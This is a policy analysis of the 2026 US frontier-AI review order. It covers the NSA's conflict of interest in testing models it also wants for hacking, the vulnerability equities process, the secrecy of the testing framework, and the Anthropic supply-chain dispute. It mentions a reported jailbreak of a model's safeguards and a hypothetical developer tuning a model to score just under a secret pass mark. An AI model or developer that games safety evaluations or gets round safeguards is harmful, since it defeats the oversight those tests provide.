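The June order says that its review creates no mandatory licence. Within a month, many observers had concluded that the government had introduced one anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary preapproval scheme, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the directive had created an arbitrary licensing regime. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), called the voluntary scheme "obviously kind of mandatory". The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. It reasons that OpenAI's agreement to the government's request was not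 entirely free, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

A White House official denied this to CNBC in July, saying that the administration does not approve AI releases, that companies work with government experts voluntarily, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished version of CNBC's report, also quotes a person familiar with the plans who said that future early releases would need explicit approval for each partner. The later index of withheld government records supports that person's account, since it lists emails clearing such partners.

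From 12 June Anthropic legally needed a licence to give foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and faced penalties if it did so without one, so the requirement was more than "de facto". But it was closer to a product recall than to the licence a drug company needs before it can sell a new medicine, because Anthropic had already released the models. Although Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, the government still acted when Anthropic refused to withdraw the model.

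The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence for the critics, because the government made its request before release and OpenAI waited for approval. However, no law required OpenAI to wait, and Axios' source said the company was already working with officials on the release before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay just to stay on good terms with the government.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, made the clearest link between the voluntary review and the legal threat. In July a congressman asked him how the government could make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure, S&P Global (2026) reported. Because Kessler administers export controls, companies have good reason to treat the review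 as compulsory.

Even so, the threat has limits. Export law does not stop a company from serving Americans, so a developer could keep selling to them if it checked its customers' citizenship. Checking would be expensive and unpopular, but it would be easier for a company with a few hundred business customers than for one with hundreds of millions of users. A court might also reject the government's theory that access is an export. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. But few companies would want to test this in court, since even a ban that a judge later overturned could cost them weeks of sales.

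The critics are therefore right that a developer with a model as capable as GPT-5.6 should expect to need the government's agreement. But this is not an ordinary licensing system, which would have published rules about who needs permission and how to get it. A developer such as Alder Labs might prefer a formal licence, because it could then appeal a refusal.

### Whose judgement was it?

Lutnick signed the June directive, but at least four parts of the government influenced it. Bessent received Amazon's warning, and he and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. A White House official said they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

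Kessler gave Congress a different account, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the civilian testing centre, and did not describe any particular test. He also confirmed that the directive had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter did not require their approval.

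The two accounts could both be true if the NSA and CAISI each looked at the jailbreak. Neither has published its findings. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they already held that view of the old safeguards before the ban took effect, it is hard to see how their assessment could have justified it.

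The NSA also had little more than a day for its check, unless it had heard about the jailbreak before Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June. Lutnick's letter went out late the next afternoon. The agency might have reproduced the attack, or only confirmed that the report looked credible. On the public evidence, the NSA's opinion helped convince officials who were already worried, but political appointees at the Treasury, the White House and Commerce decided to act.

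The agency also took part in the technical talks that followed, which Commerce led, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The agency's power to designate covered models played no part in the directive, because officials had not yet built the classified benchmark. In the 1990s the NSA regularly advised on licence requests for encryption, and exporters knew they had to satisfy it, but in June 2026 Anthropic could not tell whether it had to satisfy the NSA, CAISI or the Treasury Secretary.

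## When the reviewer also wants to use the model

As NSA director, General Joshua Rudd decides which models count as covered frontier models. He also leads Cyber Command, whose hackers want the strongest models for their own work. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios in April 2026 that the command was building systems to let its operators switch between models from any company or country, including China. The NSA's own spies have a similar interest in using the strongest models.

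Suppose an American company makes a router that a foreign ministry and several thousand American businesses all use. The NSA reads the ministry's traffic through a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. Alder Labs, the invented developer, offers the government its model Heron, and the testers run it on the router's software. If Heron finds the flaw, the NSA learns that other people will soon be able to find it too. The NSA ought to warn the manufacturer, but then it would lose access to the ministry's traffic.

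The same interest could affect other decisions. The manufacturer would be an obvious choice for early access to Heron, but it would probably use Heron to find and repair the flaw. A delay would give the NSA more time to use Heron against targets that could not yet check their own systems with it. A tester who found a way round Heron's safeguards should report it to Alder, but an agency that wanted Heron's help with hacking might prefer to keep the method to itself.

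No public evidence shows that the NSA has let such interests influence the review. Its power over early access also seems limited, since the National Cyber Director's office has handled the lists of partners. The agency has its own reasons to want the router repaired, especially if the armed forces use it. But the officials who weigh these reasons work for an organisation that also gains from leaving the router unrepaired.

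### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that different agencies have in a decision. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, the government has used flaws offensively since at least the 1990s but had no interagency process for weighing them until 2010. The privacy group EPIC says the original policy put the process's secretariat in the NSA's defensive arm. In January 2014, President Obama made disclosure the default.

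The public could not read the rules in full until November 2017, when the first Trump administration published a 14-page charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that has the flaw describes it, names the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
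| Notice | The secretariat, which the NSA runs, alerts the other members | One business day |
| Response | Members with a stake in the flaw agree or object | Five business days |
| Talks | Any objectors try to reach agreement with the agency that submitted it | Seven business days |
| Decision | If they fail, the Equities Review Board looks for a consensus, and votes if it can't find one | The board meets monthly |
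| Disclosure | An agency tells the manufacturer, if that was the decision | Seven business days, where possible |
| Retention | The board reconsiders any flaw that it kept | Every year |

A member with a stake in the flaw can contest the result through the National Security Council, whose staff chair the board. Ten bodies have seats: the departments of Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command belong to the Defense Department's delegation, so they cannot outvote the rest. OODA Loop expects Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security to lean towards disclosing flaws, and Defense and the intelligence agencies to lean towards keeping them secret.

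The members weigh four kinds of interest. The first is defensive, and covers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. The second is the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and whether other methods would do. The third and fourth are the government's relations with companies and with foreign partners. The charter favours disclosure unless an agency can demonstrate an "overriding interest" in using the flaw, but it assigns no weights, so two honest officials could easily disagree about the router.

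Rob Joyce had run the NSA's hacking unit before he published the charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator. He argued that the government needed to keep some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

The charter exempts badly configured equipment and products designed without any security from the board's vote. More importantly, it also exempts flaws that are subject to agreements with partners or involve sensitive operations. The agency that has such a flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are. The details are in a classified annex. Schneier (2017), in *New White House Announcement on the Vulnerability Equities Process*, called these exemptions "giant loopholes" that almost anything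 could fall through.

The NSA's collection may be smaller than many people assume. In 2016 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the agency held dozens of unknown flaws, while most of his audience at a hacker conference had guessed hundreds (Fortune, 2016). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but it did not say how many the board had kept.

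### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, letting an operator take over a machine remotely without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and gained a great deal of intelligence from it, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. Schneier infers that the NSA found the flaw after the equities process began in 2010, though "more than five years" would also fit an earlier date. Nobody outside the government knows whether the board considered the flaw.

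In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The first batch exploited flaws in security equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey, in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, concluded that under the government's stated policy the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" those flaws to the manufacturers.

The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using it to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, and estimated that hospitals and clinics had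 cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The NSA was only partly responsible. Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and computers with the patch were safe from EternalBlue. An earlier warning would also have alerted attackers to the flaw, as patches often do. But users would have had years to install the patch or replace their machines, and the attackers would have had to write their own exploit instead of using one that a well-funded intelligence agency had built and tested.

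The charter came out six months later. *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* (Henderson, 2017) presents it as part of the government's response. However, publishing the rules does not prevent theft. Someone who stole a copy of Heron from the NSA could use it to find many new flaws, whereas EternalBlue exploited only one.

### Mythos inside the NSA

On 5 June 2026, three days after Trump signed the order on model review, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the NSA was using Anthropic's model to attack foreign systems. About six Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency. *Самую закрытую модель Anthropic дали разведке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes such operations as planned, so it is unclear whether any had begun.

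In August, the New York Times gave a more cautious account of the agency's experiments with Mythos. According to Defense One's summary, the NSA was testing how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, as well as testing American military defences. Identifying weaknesses falls short of breaking in, so the account does not confirm the June reports, but it does show that the agency was assessing Mythos as a possible weapon while its director was responsible for judging which models were dangerous.

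CISA did not have Mythos in the spring and was still waiting for it in June, when the White House was considering whether to let it scan federal agencies' systems with the model (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). An administration that put fixing vulnerabilities first would probably have given CISA the model as early as the NSA got it.

The NSA also has to negotiate with the companies whose models it judges. Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on certain military uses, so the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA got exceptions that let it keep working with the company. Suppose Alder refuses to let the agency use Heron for attacks, and a week later the director designates Heron as a covered model. The decision might be fair, but Alder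 could not check whether it was and would suspect a punishment. The opposite bias is also possible, since an agency that depends on Heron might be reluctant to upset Alder.

The June export controls temporarily cut off some of the NSA's access. Besides the analysts who lost Mythos 5, the agency's red teams reportedly lost Mythos too, because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. One of Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions.

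Officials restricted a model that the NSA was using, and the agency could not prevent it. This is evidence against the idea that the NSA's desire for models drives every government decision. The NSA may also have learned not to rely on a single supplier. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, had already argued in April that the NSA and Cyber Command needed models from every American developer, because nobody could predict whose would be best next. The review gives the NSA an early look at the strongest models.

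### Must a flaw found during a review enter the process?

The charter applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw that is not public, whether a person or a program found it. If NSA testers run Heron on the router's software and find a flaw that nobody in the government knew about, the charter, on its ordinary reading, requires the NSA to submit it.

No published rule says this specifically about AI reviews. Executive Order 14409 never mentions the equities process, and the August framework, which might, is secret. The charter is also only an executive policy, so the router's manufacturer could not go to court to enforce it. Several things could keep a flaw out of the process:

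- The order makes the government's access to a model subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". These presumably protect Alder's secrets. But if an agreement with Alder also covered what Heron finds in other companies' products, officials could treat the flaw as exempt under the rule on partner agreements.
- The NSA could build its tests from flaws that it already holds. If Heron found one of those, the agency would have no new flaw to submit, although it would have good reason to ask the board to reconsider the old one.
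- A tester could record only that Heron had succeeded, without working out which flaw it had used. The government would then have a score but might not understand the flaw well enough to report it.

Where the testing takes place matters too. If Heron runs on Alder's servers, Alder may be able to see the flaw and report it to the manufacturer itself, but if the NSA runs its own copy, Alder will probably never know about it.

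The number of flaws could also overwhelm the board. Suppose Heron finds 500 new ones in a month and the members disagree about 100 of them. Discussing each of those for half an hour would take 50 hours, and the board normally meets once a month. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process should change because AI will discover so many flaws. Michael Daniel oversaw the process as Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, so he knows how much work it could handle.

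AI also weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied a private collection of flaws unknown to the public and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of them in a year. At that rate, outsiders have about a 25 percent chance of finding a given flaw within five years. If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50 percent, the five-year chance would be 97 percent. The NSA would then gain much less from keeping the router flaw secret, and doing so would put American businesses in more danger.

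But scarcity could push the agency the other way. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) points out that faster discovery could leave governments with fewer flaws to use. If the foreign ministry starts checking its own systems with AI, the NSA may become more reluctant to give up any flaw that still works. However, if Heron can find a replacement in an afternoon, the agency loses very little by reporting the old flaw.

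### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2 of the order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, promised to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". Participation is voluntary for companies. The clearinghouse is supposed to check AI-generated reports, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and help get fixes to those who need them.

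Gold Eagle passes flaws to manufacturers through a system at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA aims to make each flaw public at the same time as the manufacturer and the person who reported it. This route is designed to get flaws repaired and includes no vote on whether to keep one for spying. The order does not require the NSA to send Gold Eagle everything it finds during model reviews, but doing so would remove much of the conflict over findings.

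The clearinghouse could also give the NSA new flaws to use. The Department of War helps to manage it, and the government hasn't said whether NSA staff can read reports before manufacturers have fixed the flaws. If they can, they could use a flaw in the meantime without asking the board's permission to keep it. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists as open questions whether the scheme will share every flaw in the same way and how long participants will keep findings to themselves. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, warned that without more money for analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months.

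The order also asks the clearinghouse to "deconflict" scanning, which ordinarily means stopping two teams from searching the same software. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that Moussouris thought the government could realistically do this for its own agencies. But an official could use the same power to steer a company away from the router because the NSA was using its flaw. Nobody has reported this happening, and outside researchers would still be free to search the router.

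Moussouris also called a central store of unrepaired flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", because a thief could get them all at once. The Shadow Brokers' theft shows that this can happen even to an organisation that specialises in secrecy. Gold Eagle can reduce the danger by moving flaws through quickly, but the NSA has to store any flaw it wants to keep using.

### Splitting the NSA, or joining it more closely

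After Edward Snowden's leaks, Obama appointed five advisers, including former CIA deputy director Michael Morell, to review American surveillance. In December 2013 they recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. They also recommended that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command. A separate defensive agency would have no spying operations to protect, and companies that distrusted the NSA might be more willing to talk to the new agency. That distrust was particularly strong then because of the reports about Dual_EC_DRBG.

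Obama adopted a policy close to another of their recommendations, that the government should normally have unknown flaws repaired, but he did not split the NSA. In 2016 its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, instead merged the defensive directorate with the one that collected intelligence, to make it easier for the two sides to share their skills and knowledge. Critics feared that companies would hesitate to bring their security problems to people who also worked with spies.

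The NSA partly changed course in 2019, when it created a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head. In January 2020 it announced that it had told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates. An attacker could have used the flaw to make harmful software look trustworthy, so it would also have been valuable for spying. The case shows that a combined agency can give up a useful flaw, but not how often the NSA does so, because the agency chooses which disclosures to publicise.

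Britain also kept the two missions together. Its National Cyber Security Centre opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, so that its staff could draw on secret intelligence while dealing openly with companies. In 2018 GCHQ published its rules for deciding whether to disclose flaws. Like the American rules, they favour disclosure by default, but the most difficult cases go to a committee chaired by the Centre's chief executive. This gives a defender more authority than the NSA's defenders have, though departments outside intelligence have more votes in the American system. A manufacturer might reasonably prefer a system with both features.

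Those who want to keep the missions together argue that attackers make the best defenders or, as the subtitle of Antipov's summary puts it, that the best defence is built through good attack. There is a lot of truth in this. People who break into networks know which weaknesses matter in practice, and Healey and Daniel recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the manufacturers. If the government moved the defenders elsewhere, the defenders would have to compete for the same specialists and might learn about foreign attacks more slowly.

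This argument supports choosing a tester with attack skill, but a tester can have that skill without an attack mission. A bank's red team breaks into the bank's own systems and has no reason to leave the flaws it finds unfixed. Mozilla's engineers found and fixed hundreds of bugs in Firefox, and they run no spying operations. As models like Mythos make attack skill easier to acquire, the NSA's secret knowledge of what foreign services are doing becomes the stronger reason to involve it, and the agency can share some of that knowledge with a separate tester.

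If the agency were split, its spies would still want Heron. They could buy access, and they might press the new defensive agency for its test results. The government could solve part of the problem more easily by requiring testers to send every new flaw found during a review straight to the manufacturer, without a vote. The NSA could then use Heron for spying only under a separate contract, with different staff. The rule would be hard to police, because the NSA could repeat the search as a customer the next day and take any flaw it found through the ordinary equities process. But Alder would at least know that volunteering for a safety review had not given the NSA new flaws.

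That assurance would matter more if developers lost the right to refuse access. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

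## Secrecy, accountability and political control

The NSA's conflicts of interest matter more because outsiders mostly can't check its decisions under Executive Order 14409. The test and the threshold are secret, and officials choose who sees the results.

### How much of the test needs to be secret

In an article for Tech Policy Press, Merve Hickok, who leads a research group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compared the review with the approval of drugs and cars. In those fields, officials publish their criteria, take comments on them and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually read. A company that loses can point to the rule it thinks an official misapplied, which Alder Labs, the invented developer, could not do. Hickok adds that developers without security clearances may never learn how their models scored. Researchers can't check whether the NSA treats two similar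 models alike.

Hickok also gives the main argument for secrecy: a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Suppose one task requires Heron, Alder's model, to evade a particular monitoring program on a copy of a government network. A foreign spy who read the task would learn which program the government relies on. If no task covered a technique the spy used, the spy might guess that the NSA didn't know about it.

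This is a good reason to hide the tasks, but not the rest of the scheme. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker, but wants them to publish the criteria and the definitions of terms such as "covered model" and "state of the art". Alder would find a definition like "can take over a simulated company network without human help" very useful, and publishing it would hardly help a spy.

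Whether to publish the exact pass mark is a harder question. If Alder knew that a model had to score below 60 percent to pass, it could submit a version of Heron that scored 58. Officials could publish the criteria and keep the number secret, but Alder would then still not know whether a borderline score would pass.

Londoño goes too far when he concludes that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. He assumes that testing is meant to reassure the public. A secret test can't do that, but it can still find a fault in time for the developer to fix it. He argues more persuasively that a customer, such as a hospital, can't tell whether a model misbehaved because the customer set it up badly or because the testers missed something. He also asks whether a developer would still be liable for harm if the government had failed to catch its false safety claims.

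### The halt to CAISI's reports

Secrecy soon extended to the civilian testers too. In June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). This was reportedly an instruction, not a classification decision. An instruction is easier to give because no official has to formally find that publication would cause damage.

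Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, protested in a letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and did not object to its involvement. But Budd (2026) argued that published findings help everyone who builds or tests models, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese products. He asked officials to let the centre work alongside the security agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible".

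The centre has resumed publishing only in part. The assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). This presumably refers to findings about particular models, because the centre has continued to publish guidance on methods. Some of its work also reaches the public through companies. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of the risks models pose in chemistry, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the first product of a partnership with the centre.

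Outsiders can therefore still read the centre's advice on testing models, but they seldom learn what its own tests found, especially when the models are American. In late 2024 the centre, under its old name, published the results of pre-release tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The only evaluation it is known to have published since the June instruction was of a Chinese model.

Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both published detailed success rates for Mythos Preview. Officials could argue that the model changed the situation, since criminals can use a public ranking of models by hacking skill to choose one, but CAISI's silence keeps little from criminals when those rates are already public. It also deprives American banks and hospitals of an independent check on developers' claims about their own products.

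### Why Congress built the checks

The public can't watch an intelligence agency directly, so the United States relies on people with security clearances to do it. Much of this system dates from a 1975–76 investigation by a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho.

The Church Committee found that three telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for 30 years. No law required them to, and officials had privately assured them in the 1940s that they would not be prosecuted. By the early 1970s, NSA analysts were picking out about 150,000 telegrams a month to read. The agency had also searched its intercepts for the names of more than a thousand Americans, including civil rights and anti-war activists. No court had approved any of this. The committee also found that presidents of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon,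 had used intelligence agencies to collect political information.

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a special court to approve certain kinds of spying inside the United States.

The telegram programme is an uncomfortable precedent for the AI review because it also depended on a few large companies volunteering to help the NSA on secret terms. Unlike the telegram programme, the AI review is publicly known, and testing Heron does not in itself give the NSA anyone's messages. But the telegram programme shows that a voluntary arrangement can last for decades without a legal basis or outside checks.

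### What the overseers can see

**The intelligence committees** are best placed to see what the NSA does. By law, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They could ask for the benchmark and compare Heron's result with a rival's. But officials might argue that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity, and much of the review takes place in the White House, the Treasury and other departments, which other committees oversee. Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress.

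The leaks by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the public can remain unaware of a surveillance programme even when its overseers know about it. The NSA had been collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The special court had secretly approved the programme since 2006, and officials had briefed the intelligence committees. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden could not correct him without revealing a secret. The leaks showed three months later that the answer was false, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

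Secret oversight does sometimes work. In 2011 the special court found that part of another NSA programme violated the Constitution, and the agency had to change it. The public learned of this only in 2013, when the government released the ruling after the leaks.

**Inspectors general** investigate waste and wrongdoing inside their own agencies. The NSA's inspector general could read the benchmark and find out, for example, whether testers had moved the threshold after seeing Heron's score, but would be less able to judge whether the tasks measured the right thing. No inspector general covers the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which ran the framework and handled the lists of partners. Inspectors general also lack job security. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, including the Defense Department's.

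**The Freedom of Information Act** covers the NSA and most of the other offices involved, so Hickok is wrong to suggest that nobody can use it here. But officials can withhold classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberations, and a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities. In September the White House science office gave the nonprofit Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything in them was blacked out except the names of two officials. The nonprofit's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that this much secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Her lawsuit later produced the index of 30 withheld records. Judges can read withheld documents in private, but they usually accept officials' word about what would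 damage national security.

The courts would probably be little help to Alder if it only wanted to remove the label "covered frontier model". Judges normally review an agency's decision only once it has legal consequences, and the order attaches none to the label. If the case went ahead anyway, the government could try to keep the benchmark out of court by claiming it was a state secret. Alder would have a better chance if officials used the label as a reason to ban sales or cancel contracts. Anthropic was able to challenge a Pentagon label in court in 2026 because that label had consequences.

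### The supply-chain designation

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic had already agreed to uses such as hacking foreign systems, and it dropped most of its remaining restrictions. But it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

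On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. The first threat treated the company as too dangerous to use, even though the second treated it as essential.

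Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) distinguished the two laws the Pentagon relied on, a defence procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the government exclude suppliers whose products might help a spy or saboteur. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, writes that officials had never publicly used the procurement statute against any company, and had publicly used the 2018 act only once, against a Swiss firm with Russian ties.

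Two courts have reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the procurement statute on 27 August. She found in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the military had installed them. The government backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

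The remaining complaint was that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. Lin found that the officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a proper chance to respond. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract after announcing the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The Pentagon's supporters reply that the military can't depend on a supplier that might object to a mission. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute (Thayer 2026), argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. This concern is a good reason to change suppliers, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever it liked, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's announcement that contractors must stop all business with Anthropic. Justice Department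 lawyers did not defend that position in court. They accepted that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk in the Pentagon's systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority also rejected the constitutional objections.

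Neither ruling is likely to be final. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) said in August that the government would probably appeal against Lin's decision. In October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

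Anthropic's experience would worry other developers whichever side wins in court. Some defence contractors began switching to other suppliers within days, and the company was still in court in November. Hegseth's decision was separate from the model review, but the NSA's director answers to him. If Hegseth were angry with Alder, he could press for an unfavourable finding on Heron, and Alder would not see even a four-page memorandum.

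### Rewards for friends

Officials can also use the review to do favours. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that early access to the best models is valuable, that the order gives no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", and that the leading developers helped to design the scheme. It quotes the law firm A&O Shearman, which urged companies to approach the agencies "proactively" and position themselves to be chosen. The advice shows that the firm's lawyers expected access to depend partly on good relations with officials.

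Officials have the opportunity to favour some companies over others, but there is little proof so far that they have done so. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon shortly after the break with Anthropic, yet in June officials restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models too. The government has also discussed using Mythos in sensitive work despite its dispute with Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the June export ban raised questions about whether the Pentagon feud had played a part, which allies of the administration denied. Amazon's report of a jailbreak gave officials a separate reason to act. Publishing the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them would make such suspicions much easier to test.

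### Would a civilian agency be safer?

The president can remove the NSA's director, a military officer, at any time. On 3 April 2025 the Pentagon removed General Timothy Haugh, who had led the agency for just over a year, and his civilian deputy, Wendy Noble. Its spokesman gave no reason, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated*. *Trump fires NSA chief, far-right activist takes credit* (Hubenko, 2025) reported that the far-right activist Laura Loomer took credit and that Trump apparently acted at her urging. Nobody has linked the dismissals to AI, since they came more than a year before the order. But they might make a later director hesitate to clear a model from a company that the president dislikes.

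The rest of the intelligence leadership has also been unstable. In June 2026 the acting Director of National Intelligence removed about 50 career and political staff within a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Civilian officials have fared no better. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic. A Commerce official told the Daily Signal only that the department had decided to go in another direction, and the paper's sources said that Burns was still completing the paperwork for the job (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall,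 resigned within months, and the centre has had only an acting head since.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials would alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

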